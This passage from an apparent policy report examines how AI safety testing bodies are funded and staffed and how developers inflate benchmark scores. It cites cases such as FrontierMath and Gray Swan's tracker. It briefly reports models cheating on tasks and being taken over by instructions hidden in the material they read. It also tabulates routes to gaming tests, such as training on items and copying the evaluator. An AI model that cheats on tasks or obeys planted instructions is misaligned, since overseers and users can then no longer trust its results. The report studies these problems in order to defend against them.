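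Charitable money can also have ties to developers. AVERI, the nonprofit that led *Frontier AI Auditing*, studies and promotes independent audits. When AVERI launched in January 2026, Fortune reported that the nonprofit had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, including gifts from current and former staff of leading AI companies, though not from executives. Such donors may want stricter oversight of their employers, but they may also own shares in those companies. A body that bans money from developers therefore needs to decide whether the ban covers their employees, and how large a gift from an employee must be before it names the donor.

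### What OpenAI's money bought in FrontierMath

FrontierMath tests mathematics rather than safety, but it is the clearest known case of a developer gaining access to test items through payment. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, introduced it in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its hundreds of original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The best models at the time solved under 2% of them. Epoch stressed that the problems were unpublished.

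On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned. In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had learned of OpenAI's role only from that announcement. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six major contributors hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access to the benchmark, and that most of them were unsure they would have taken part if they had known.

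Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch was still preparing that set when OpenAI announced its score. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. The contract barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 launch. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it did not do so systematically or name the company.

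No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But a developer that has the problems can still use them to see which branches of mathematics the test covers, compare versions of a model, and publish the best result. OpenAI's rivals couldn't do this, so even an honest score for o3 was not comparable with theirs.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have insisted on the right to tell its contributors about the funding. Epoch promised to be clearer with them from the start about who was paying and who could see their work. It also ran its own tests, and in April 2025 it found that the released version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems, well below OpenAI's figure. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one announced in December, OpenAI may have allowed it more computing time, and the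 two tests used different selections of problems.

The withheld solutions later allowed Epoch to check more directly whether access had inflated OpenAI's score. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, a harder set, and Epoch withheld the solutions to the other 20. When Epoch tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4 in early 2026, the model solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. If access had inflated the score, one would expect a higher success rate on the 28. The numbers are small and the 20 problems may have been easier, but Epoch could not have made the comparison without a withheld set.

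The damage came mainly from two contract terms, which gave the funder ownership of the test items and required the body to keep quiet about the funder. A body can accept a developer's money without agreeing to either term. It can keep ownership of every item, give the funder no more access than other developers have, and publish the agreement before anyone writes a question. If a developer refuses these conditions, it presumably wants something besides a better test.

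### Test makers that sell to developers

Some companies publish tests of models made by developers they hope to have as customers. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with 17 tests of how leading models behave as agents. Developers also pay Gray Swan to assess the safeguards of AI systems. To keep this conflict of interest from affecting its public evaluations, Gray Swan says it funds them itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica.

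When a company funds a tracker itself, a developer can't pay for a particular public ranking. But the company's money comes from its customers, and if those include ranked developers, they still pay for the tracker indirectly. Gray Swan could lose paid work by publishing a bad result. To judge how serious that risk is, readers would need to know which ranked developers are customers and roughly what share of its income they provide.

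Gray Swan is releasing 12 new tests that it developed with Nvidia, but the published results offer a little reassurance that the partnership did not earn Nvidia a flattering score. Gray Swan's tracker ranks Nvidia's open models among the worst. Attackers took control of one of these models in 94.3% of cases within 15 attempts, using instructions hidden in the material it was reading.

A testing body can also have non-financial ties to the developers it tests. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety and security committee. An OpenAI model had the lowest rate of cheating on tasks in the new tracker, at 0.8%. The result may well be right, and nothing suggests otherwise, but separate budgets don't address this kind of link. The tracker needs a disclosure next to the score, and preferably someone outside Gray Swan to repeat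 the test.

Scale AI wrote DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, with CAISI under a cooperative research and development agreement announced in February 2025. Under US law, a government laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement, but it cannot give its partner money. Scale therefore had to cover its own costs, which is a good bargain for a centre with $10 million a year. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale then tested about 30 leading models and found that they often answered questions even after identifying the information as potentially harmful, according to FedScoop.

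Scale has a commercial interest in the arrangement. Max Fenkell, its head of government relations, told FedScoop that the company could build such tests "over and over again" in any field the government cared about. If the centre comes to depend on Scale for tests, it may find it hard to reject a weak one, or to keep using a good one after Scale loses interest.

In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Meta's shares carry no votes, so they give it no formal power over DualChem and no right to see the questions. Still, a developer owns nearly half of the firm that wrote a government test and ran it on leading models. Scale also sells training data to developers, and chemists who write test questions could later write training material.

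CAISSI could deal with most of this in the agreement. It could require Scale to use different staff for the two kinds of work, name the people with access to the questions, and report any contact with Meta about the test. It could also insist on running the official tests itself, but that would cost money, and the centre turned to a partner partly because it has so little.

### A fund that developers pay into

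Koivula and Tlaie propose a way for developers to fund testing without choosing their own assessors. Leading AI companies would pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and select and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group set up by leading developers, could provide the initial funding.

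A company that spends $19 billion a year would contribute $9.5 million, and one that spends $100 billion would contribute $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare these amounts with the fees that large American companies pay their financial auditors. A few such contributions would exceed the budgets of MLCommons and both government institutes combined. The proposal concerns assessors of whole models and companies, but the same fund could pay to maintain a shared test suite.

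Evidence from pollution audits gives the idea some support. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

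The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the central pool contributed by itself. Repeat measurements may have contributed as much. An AI test is also harder to repeat than a chimney reading, because a developer can change its system between runs. Brundage and colleagues consider the evidence on payment models too thin to recommend one. They list other candidates, such as payment by insurers, who lose money if an assessor understates a risk, or by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they also have an interest in how assessors are paid.

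A levy on capital spending would also fall unevenly, because some developers build their own data centres while others rent computing power from cloud companies. A developer that rents everything might owe almost nothing, even if its models are among the most capable. Companies could also keep disputing which buildings and chips count as general-purpose AI. A levy on the computing power used for training, whether owned or rented, would be harder to avoid.

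Developers can also stop paying into a voluntary fund. If an assessor chosen by the fund published a damaging report, the developer could leave, and its competitors might wonder why they were still contributing. A law that made payment compulsory would prevent this but would give the government some influence over the fund. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors also depend on developers for access to future models and may soften their findings to keep it. A pooled fund doesn't remove that pressure unless contributors also have to provide access.

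### When funders leave

Suppose a hypothetical body takes in and spends $6 million a year. Five developers pay $0.8 million each, and the other $2 million comes from smaller members, grants and test fees. If one developer leaves, the body loses 13% of its income, which it could survive by delaying some hiring. If three leave, it loses 40%, or $2.4 million a year. Several could easily leave at once, because more than one may get bad grades on a stricter version of the test.

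The remaining $3.6 million might cover salaries and rent but little else. The body would then probably spend less on new test items, since nobody would notice they were missing for the first few months. It would keep issuing grades based on an ageing hidden test set.

A reserve would give the body time to respond to lost income: $3 million in savings could cover the $2.4 million annual gap for 15 months. Multi-year contracts also give it time, particularly if they end in different years. Suppose the developers have signed three-year contracts, with two ending after this year, two after next year and one the year after that. If three developers, one from each group, decide at the start of this year to leave, the body's income stays at $6 million this year, then falls to $5.2 million, $4.4 million and $3.6 million over the next three years.

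| Protection | How long the body can keep spending $6 million a year after three developers decide to leave |
|---|---|
| None | No time at all |
| $3 million reserve | 15 months |
| Staggered three-year contracts | 12 months |
| Reserve and contracts | 39 months |

The combination works well because the contracts keep the funding gap small at first, so the reserve lasts longer. If the three departing developers were instead those whose contracts ended soonest, the body would have 31 months, still about twice what the reserve alone would give it. That is probably enough time to find new members or cut costs without neglecting the test.

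Existing standards bodies vary widely in how much they have saved. The next table compares MLCommons with two other technology standards consortia: Khronos, best known for graphics standards, and OASIS Open, which works on software and security standards. The figures for Khronos and OASIS Open come from ProPublica's *The Khronos Group Inc* and *Oasis Open*. The last column divides net assets (what a body owns minus what it owes) by annual spending.

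| Body, 2024 | Income | Spending | Net assets | Months of spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khronos | $3.88 million | $4.49 million | $5.69 million | 15 |
| MLCommons | $7.82 million | $8.17 million | $4.55 million | 7 |
| OASIS Open | $4.63 million | $4.22 million | $1.40 million | 4 |

These estimates are generous because net assets can include money that a body can't spend quickly, such as unpaid invoices. MLCommons and Khronos both spent more than they earned that year. A deficit of $350,000 is not an emergency for MLCommons, but a body that plans to grade its own funders should build up its savings while those funders are still content. If the invented body saved 5% of its income each year, it would need ten years to reach $3 million.

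Multi-year contracts are quicker to arrange, and technology consortia already use them. The agreement of the GraphQL Foundation, which supports a language for requesting data, makes paying the fees an "irrevocable, binding obligation". OpenSearch, a foundation for open-source search software, requires its premier members to commit for an initial two years. But they renew yearly after that, so the protection ends just as the body becomes established. A testing body would do better to have its members renew for three years at a time, before it announces a new version of the test rather than after the first grades come out.

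A body can also limit how much any one developer pays. If the invented body capped each developer's payment at 5% of the body's income, or $0.3 million, losing three developers would reduce that income by 15% instead of 40%. But it would first have to replace $2.5 million a year, which is what 28 large companies would pay at MLCommons' published rate. Few bodies could recruit that many companies soon after starting, so a new one may need the larger payments for a while, with a published date for reducing them.

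Neither savings nor funding contracts can make a developer submit its next model for testing. A company could pay its dues on time for three years and submit nothing. If a chatbot is on public sale, the body can buy ordinary access and test it without the developer submitting it, provided the terms of use allow this.

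## Choosing experts and keeping them independent

Many of the people who know how to test advanced AI systems work for the companies that make them or earn fees from those companies. In October 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held an online workshop on testing by outsiders. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), all four speakers on the panel about current practice worked for AI companies (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Hugging Face). In the keynote, Humane Intelligence's chief executive, Rumman Chowdhury, criticised the usual arrangement, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

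A testing body that refused experts whose employers have a stake in its tests would lose much of the available knowledge. If it admitted them without limits, it could end up with a test that suits those employers. Standards bodies in older industries have the same problem with makers of boilers and electrical parts. They mostly admit experts with a stake in the outcome but restrict what those experts can decide.

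### Interest categories and the one-third limit

An interest category is a group of committee members with the same stake, such as developers, users or public bodies. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits the organisations that write American National Standards, uses these categories to judge whether a committee is balanced. Under its rulebook, the Essential Requirements, no category should make up "more than one-third of the membership" of a committee that deals with safety-related standards (ANSI, 2021). On other committees, a category can be larger as long as it is not a majority.

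ANSI calls these criteria "historical", so they are the usual test of balance rather than an absolute ceiling, and it may ask an organisation what it did to attract members from other categories. It does enforce the rulebook, and told accredited organisations to confirm by 9 March that they complied with the 2025 edition or risk losing their accreditation (ANSI, 2026). Some organisations, such as AARST (2026), an association of radon specialists, also write the limit into their own procedures.

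NIST, the US standards agency, treats ANSI's rulebook as the final authority whenever its Information Technology Laboratory develops an American National Standard (*Procedures for the Development of American National Standards*, 2025). AILuminate is not an American National Standard, so MLCommons doesn't have to follow ANSI's one-third limit.

With a two-thirds vote, the limit on developers' seats keeps them from blocking a rule change on their own. For example, a hypothetical committee of 24 members needs 16 votes to change its rules. Someone proposes to replace AILuminate's old disclaimer rule for financial advice with one that fails a chatbot for unsound advice, and every developer on the committee objects. The other 16 members can still pass the proposal if developers have eight seats, but if developers have nine, only 15 votes are left and the proposal fails.

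Eight is therefore the most seats developers can have without a veto. If all eight opposed a proposal, it would still fail if even one of the other 16 members was absent or unconvinced. If developers had six seats, the other 18 members could pass the proposal without two of their own votes.

The count also depends on how the committee classifies consultants. Suppose four members of the example committee work for consultancies, and two of them earn most of their income from AI developers.

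| Invented committee of 24 | Counted by employer | Counted by who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 8 | 10 |
| Other consultants | 4 | 2 |
| University researchers | 6 | 6 |
| Public bodies and consumer groups | 6 | 6 |
| Votes available if all developers object | 16 | 14 |
| Can developers block a change? | No | Yes |

The committee's members are the same, but reclassifying the consultants has given developers ten of the 24 seats, which exceeds the one-third limit and lets them block any change they dislike. Reclassifying one consultant would have been enough to break the limit. The body could restore the balance by replacing two developers with members from other categories, or by adding six such members so that developers held ten of 30 seats.

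If the body classifies members by who pays them, it needs a threshold, because a researcher who once accepted a small speaking fee from a developer is not in the same position as a consultant on a retainer. The body could count a member as a developer if more than a tenth of their income in the past year came from developers, or if they own shares in one. A tenth is arbitrary, but publishing a figure is better than letting each consultant choose a category.

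### Who sits on the AI committees

MLCommons balances its board among academia, small companies and large companies, according to Ghosh and colleagues. These categories describe an organization's size more than its stake in the tests. A start-up and a large company that both sell chatbots would count as different interests, although both would gain from an easy test. A consumer group or a regulator doesn't fit any of the three categories.

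The AILuminate working group consists mainly of researchers and engineers, although anyone can join. It had eight workstreams with volunteer leaders, and its members chose the hazards by consensus. One of its three chairs came from Google and the other two from universities.

The AILuminate paper lists 22 main authors, whose affiliations give a rough idea of who did the work. Seven of them, or 32%, worked for companies that build AI or the chips it runs on: two for Meta, and one each for Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Qualcomm, Sony AI and Contextual AI. That share is just under the ANSI limit. Five worked for MLCommons itself. Several others came from small firms, whose clients can't be identified from an affiliation alone. If one of these authors depended on developers for most of their income, the developers' share would rise to 36%. The longer list of contributors is more varied and includes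 people from a Stanford mental-health laboratory, the Indian civic technology group Tattle and the European Commission's AI Office.

A group that decides by consensus has to know when it has reached it. ANSI's definition, which LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process* quotes for its laser safety standards, requires more than a simple majority but not unanimity, and requires the group to consider every objection and try to resolve it. Without a definition like that, the chair decides when the discussion is over, and people whose employers pay them to attend every call have an advantage.

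Outsiders know less about JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act, because it publishes no list of members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, compiled its own list for *Bias baked in* (2025), mainly from LinkedIn profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 represented companies, 24 consultancies, 23 universities and think tanks, and 13 civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list, Amazon had two, and Google had at least one.

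Companies made up 38% of the people on the list, and companies and consultancies together made up 55%. On a committee of 24, those shares would be about nine and 13 seats. But the corporate members include medical device makers and telecoms companies as well as AI developers, so they are not a single bloc.

The European Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account in February 2026. It had no official figures on members' employers, but it cited a questionnaire, launched in March 2025 by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders can't examine the results because CEN and CENELEC keep them on a platform that requires a login. In January 2025, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

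Both counts could be accurate. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the committee at more than 300 experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory identified fewer than half of its members. If the total is 300 and the group correctly classified the members it found, companies and consultancies could hold from 26% to 78% of the places, depending on where the other 157 people work. The counts may also differ because some of the questionnaire's "independents" are self-employed consultants. The committee could settle the dispute by publishing a list of its members with their employers and main clients.

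Even a complete list would not show who has the most influence. National standards bodies cast the votes in JTC 21, after agreeing their positions in their own committees. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees, and that only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. A large company can join the committee in every country where it has an office. One long-standing participant recalled that people from seven countries who made very similar points turned out to have the same line manager. A standards body that limits each interest category therefore also needs to limit each corporate group to one voting member.

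An officer on one national committee estimated, in an interview with Corporate Europe Observatory, that about 20 people there keep up with the work and at most five write the text. Many of the group's interviewees were critics of industry, and several were anonymous, but the estimate fits the way most committees work. CEN and CENELEC may have worsened the imbalance by asking small groups of already active experts to finish the most delayed drafts, since the most active experts tend to be those whose employers give them the time.

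### People affected by unsafe answers

A committee that balances companies, academics and officials can still leave out the people whom unsafe answers harm. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that AI benchmarks disadvantage marginalised users and smaller laboratories because wealthy institutions decide what counts as a good answer. They cite a study Kraft co-wrote of 20 question-answering benchmarks. Several had a disproportionate number of questions about men or Western places, and elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones.

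Their evidence is about what tests contain, and it doesn't establish that different committee members would have written a better test. But the argument is persuasive for hazard definitions, which depend on judgement. Suppose a user tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot replies with only a helpline number. An engineer might mark that answer as safe, while someone who has been through such a crisis might see it as a brush-off that would make a person less likely to ask for help again. The working group includes clinicians who can describe what their patients need, but they aren't patients themselves.

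A standards body could set up a small panel for each hazard, let organisations of affected people choose some of its members, and require the main committee to answer the panel's objections in writing. A single seat for "the public" would not be enough, because nobody can speak for suicidal teenagers, victims of fraud and targets of hate speech at once.

### Disclosing who pays

The one-third limit works only if the body knows who pays its members. On JTC 21's internal platform, even other members can see only which national standards body appointed each expert. Corporate Europe Observatory also objects to a code of conduct that, as it quotes the text, forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. The full sentence, which the Commission gives in its reply, applies only when someone uses information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with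 consent. Many professional meetings have a similar rule so that people can speak freely, but the rule doesn't justify keeping the membership list secret.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but the Observatory also asked the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. A Google employee could meet those milder requirements and keep their seat. The Commission also said it would have to assess how publishing the standards groups' membership or documents would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. Publishing members' names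 seems unlikely to reduce sales of standards, though releasing free drafts might well do so.

The European Commission maintains that the EU court ruling on access to harmonised standards doesn't extend to drafts, agendas or minutes, since these have no legal effect. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the court had taken no position on such documents or on lists of participants. She closed the inquiry on 25 November, finding no maladministration but suggesting ways for the Commission to encourage more openness (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC can still refuse to be more open.

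American standards bodies in much less prominent fields already disclose more about their committee members. AARST gives anyone who asks the name, affiliation, sponsors and interest category of each member, including consultants. ACCT (2025), which writes standards for zip lines and rope courses, requires applicants to declare any affiliation that might affect their interest category. An AI testing body could publish the same facts online, along with members' shares in developers, research grants, and free computing time or model access. University researchers may depend on free computing time or model access as much as consultants depend on fees.

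Consultants who have promised their clients confidentiality could give their clients' names to the body's staff and let the body publish only the type of client and its share of their income. If a consultant can't do that, the body should count them as a developer. It is better to settle these questions before an appointment. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) concerns a complaint in which four civil society organisations allege a conflict of interest in the Commission's choice of a special envoy for industrial AI.

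### Recusal and the boiler letter

A committee can respect every limit on seats and still let one person with a conflict of interest decide an important question. This happened in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1982. The society, ASME, publishes a boiler safety code that most states had adopted. The code required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when its water runs dangerously low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel made a competing device with a time delay, and in 1971 it won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

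John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. James also helped draft a question about time delays, which the company sent to ASME after the meeting. ASME's staff passed the question to Hardin, who prepared an answer implying that a device with a time delay was unsafe. The answer went out on ASME's letterhead without a subcommittee vote, and McDonnell & Miller used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product. When Hydrolevel complained, the subcommittee, which James chaired by then, confirmed the substance of the answer.

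The court ruled six to three that ASME was liable under antitrust law because the two men had appeared to act with its authority, even though they hadn't acted for its benefit. ASME needed a recusal rule, which requires members to step aside from decisions in which they have a stake, and a rule that no one person could answer such a question alone. A one-third limit would not have helped Hydrolevel, because two people were enough to harm it.

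AI tests constantly raise questions about how to apply their rules, such as whether a chatbot satisfies a rule requiring a disclaimer if it puts the disclaimer behind a link. An employee of a rival developer who answered that question could lower the chatbot's grade without anyone proposing a change to the standard. At least two people with no stake in the outcome should write each answer, and the standards body should publish it with their names.

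Recusal has to cover competitors as well as the company whose product is in question, because James's employer gained from a judgement on another company's device. In the invented committee, all eight developers would recuse themselves from a decision about one chatbot, leaving 16 members. If the rules still required 16 votes, one dissenting member could block any decision. The threshold should therefore be two-thirds of the members who are allowed to vote, or 11 out of 16.

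Members with a stake in a decision about a particular system should recuse themselves. Applying this rule to general questions would go too far. Every developer has a stake in the definition of hate speech, for example, so none could help write it. Limiting the number of seats developers hold is enough for general rules.

A body can also keep a whole firm out of a decision. The Commission had hired the consultancy EY to assess draft standards, but EY works for technology companies and has people on JTC 21. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about the conflict, the Commission confirmed that EY would not assess the AI standards. Instead, about a dozen officials carried out a trial review in February 2025.

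### Waiting periods between jobs

Changing employers can also compromise an expert's independence. A tester who hopes to join a developer next year may hesitate to give it a bad grade this year, and one who has just left a developer may still have friends there and own its shares. Public agencies often require a waiting period, or cooling-off period, between the two jobs. In April 2026, the Ombudsman reported on how 15 EU agencies handle such moves and issued guidelines on waiting periods and declarations of interest, according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026).

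A long ban on hiring people from developers would be a mistake, because much of their knowledge concerns current models and would be out of date after two years. It makes more sense to hire them at once, keep them away from tests of their former employer's systems for a year, and require them to sell their shares in that employer before they test any system. If they kept the shares, they would still have a financial interest in the company after the year ended.

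People who leave for a developer are a bigger risk if they have seen hidden test items, so their waiting period should depend on when those items go out of use. If the body replaces a third of its hidden set every six months, starting six months after a tester last saw it, everything the tester saw will be out of use after 18 months. After one year, a third of those items would still be in use.

A required wait before testers can join a developer is hard to enforce. California, home to many leading developers, doesn't recognise most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. The standards body can limit what departing testers know by showing each of them only part of the hidden test set and ending their access as soon as they start to negotiate with a developer. It can also keep paying people who have resigned while their knowledge becomes outdated. If a tester earned $240,000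 a year, 18 months of pay would cost $360,000, so a small body could afford this only for the few people who see the most sensitive items.

### Paying experts who have no sponsor

Setting aside seats for consumer groups achieves little if their experts can't afford to attend. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. A trade union official who follows European standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting members' comments while taking part in meetings is a full-time job. One expert from a nonprofit needed nine months to get access to the documents.

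The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standards work of every kind, including AI. The Commission puts the average annual grants at €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. The grants seem to have made a difference, as Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for quality and risk management and ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group. ECOS appears to follow the AI work without joining the technical discussions, and none of the four organisations has a vote.

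A Commission evaluation found that EU funding covers most of these organisations' costs, but civil society experts still call the funding insufficient. Both can be true, because an organisation's costs don't include work it never had enough staff to attempt.

Paying experts on a single committee need not be expensive. If the invented committee paid eight members $800 a day for one day a week, 46 weeks a year, it would spend $294,400, about 5% of the invented testing body's $6 million budget. The money should come from the body's general budget, because a developer that paid the experts directly would make them its consultants. Paying experts also gives the body some power over them, so it should appoint them for fixed terms and have no right to dismiss them for their votes.

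### Appeals and the steel conduit vote

Members need a way to challenge a decision when these safeguards fail. ANSI's due process rules (2025) allow anyone with a direct and material interest to state a position, have the committee consider it, and appeal. Someone who loses an appeal to the standards developer can then appeal to ANSI. The rules also prohibit undue financial barriers to participation.

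An appeal does little good if the people hearing it check only whether anyone broke a rule. The US National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980, the code allowed certain buildings to use steel but not plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed allowing it, and an expert panel agreed. The proposal then needed only a majority vote at the association's annual meeting.

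Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. At the meeting, their leaders used walkie-talkies to tell the recruits when and how to vote. The proposal lost 394 to 390. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which rejected the appeal, finding that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them. Indian Head then sued. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held, seven to two, that the companies could not rely on the antitrust immunity that protects lobbying of governments.

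AI working groups that admit everyone are vulnerable to the same tactic, because a developer could send 20 engineers to a single call. A body can prevent this by giving votes only to people who have already attended several meetings, and by allowing one vote per corporate group. An appeals panel should also be able to overturn a decision that followed the rules but was plainly unfair. Three members who took no part in the decision would be enough for most bodies. The panel should charge nothing, decide within a set time and publish its reasons. The old rule should stay in force until the panel decides.

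*Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube* show that companies can capture a respected safety body, but not that it happens often. Both cases reached the courts because a competitor had lost sales. If a lax definition of unsafe advice suited every developer, none would have a reason to sue, and a user harmed by bad advice would find it hard to trace the harm to a working group's vote. Internal appeals therefore matter more for AI tests than for boiler standards, and they should be open to people who aren't competitors.

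### What developers' experts should decide

The main reason to include some developers' employees despite these risks is that they know things outsiders don't. Companies test their systems with internal tools and records of real conversations, so their staff learn about failures that never appear in public. They can also warn a committee when a proposed rule would make a chatbot refuse ordinary questions about medicine. Hennessy and Mügge list technical expertise among the main reasons lawmakers leave detailed rules to standards bodies.

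Developers may also be more willing to use a test that their own people helped to write, though there is little evidence for this. Their willingness matters less where a law requires the test, and most for unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test without the developer's cooperation.

Large American technology companies wanted to use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for the quality management part of the AI Act, according to an expert who sat on both the international committee and JTC 21. The standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, which the expert said would have let companies weigh harm to people's rights against opportunity and profit. The expert also said that nobody on the international committee had objected until the issue came up in JTC 21. The Commission also found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, partly because of how it treats risk. The dispute delayed work on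 the European standard by more than a year. The account of the lobbying comes from one anonymous source, but the flaw itself isn't in doubt. By most accounts JTC 21 has the more varied membership, and its members spotted the flaw by reading a document that they could all see.

Hazard definitions are published, so developers' experts can help write them, and even vote on them, as long as they have no more than a third of the seats. If developers argue for a weak definition of unsafe financial advice, a consumer group can read the result in the standard and object.

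Outsiders cannot check how a developer's employee uses knowledge of the hidden items. The employee might honour a confidentiality agreement yet remember that the test has many questions about family loans and few about pensions, and later suggest that colleagues work on loans. People who work for developers or earn money from them should therefore have no access to the hidden set, however useful their advice might be. The body's own staff and researchers without developer funding can review the items, and government specialists can help with subjects such as nerve gas.

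This division of work makes it difficult for the committee to discuss an item that seems faulty, because its developer members can't see the item. The reviewers can instead write a similar item for the committee to discuss. If the question about putting $8,000 into a cousin's bakery turned out to be ambiguous, they could ask the committee about lending savings to a friend who runs a garage, then apply the answer to the real item.

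## Setting rules that stop developers from gaming a test

A developer can get an undeserved score without seeing a hidden item. A good grade on launch day may matter more to a developer than its long-term reputation with testers, although MLCommons believes there is "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat on AILuminate. Many ways of inflating a score break no rule. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI tests have no proctors or identity checks. Teams can train on test items, submit as often as they like and report only the results that suit them, "often within current norms".

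Five routes account for most of the risk, and a testing body can limit each of them with a rule.

| Route to a false score | How it works | Rule that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on items | The model learns how to respond to the test's own items or close copies | Keep the hidden set from developers and ban training on the practice set |
| Picking the best attempt | The developer tests many variants and publishes the luckiest | Cap the attempts and publish every official result |
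| Entering a special version | The developer tunes one version for the test and releases another | Test the product the public gets, and test it again after release |
| Copying the evaluator | The product blocks whatever the evaluator would flag | Keep the evaluator secret and have people check a sample of its verdicts |
| Learning from feedback | Each result tells the developer what to change before the next run | Report coarse grades and limit the number of runs |

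### Training on test items

Contamination is common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that contamination inflates scores, and that scores rise more with more contamination and in larger models. If the same items leak to every developer, the largest models gain the most, so the leak can change the ranking as well as the scores. A leak too small to matter for today's models could matter for larger ones.

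This research mostly concerns tests of ability, where a model can memorise the right answers. Safety items have no answer key, and reading the question about the cousin's bakery doesn't teach a model to add a disclaimer. An accidental leak of bare prompts therefore probably does less damage than a leaked maths exam. A developer can do much more damage by deliberately training a model to refuse the leaked prompts. If a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 5% of items and its developer trains it to refuse a quarter of the hidden set, its rate of unsafe answers falls to 3.75%. Adding more items doesn't help if the same share of them leaks.

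MLCommons keeps the hidden set from developers, but its rules on the practice set are less clear. Ghosh and colleagues include a questionnaire on ways the test could fail, which is an early version of the catalogue in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. According to the questionnaire, the licence for the practice set bans training on it, but developers don't have to sign an agreement not to. In its FAQ, MLCommons asks developers not to train on the practice set, then adds only that it "does not recommend" doing so. MLCommons' *Technical Users* page offers the same prompts for "iterative in-house alignment", with unlimited offline runs, so developers may not know which alignment work counts as training. A clearer rule would let developers examine their models' failures and fix the general weakness behind them, but not put the prompts or paraphrases of them into training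 data.

The body also needs a way to detect violations. One method is to include a canary, a unique piece of text that a model is unlikely to reproduce unless it trained on the file containing that text. According to the questionnaire, MLCommons had not added a canary to version 1.0.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

The best evidence on selective publication comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a leaderboard that measures popularity rather than safety. Users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and Arena calculates each model's score from these votes. In 2024, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* let developers test several variants of an unreleased model, receive the ratings privately and withdraw any variant.

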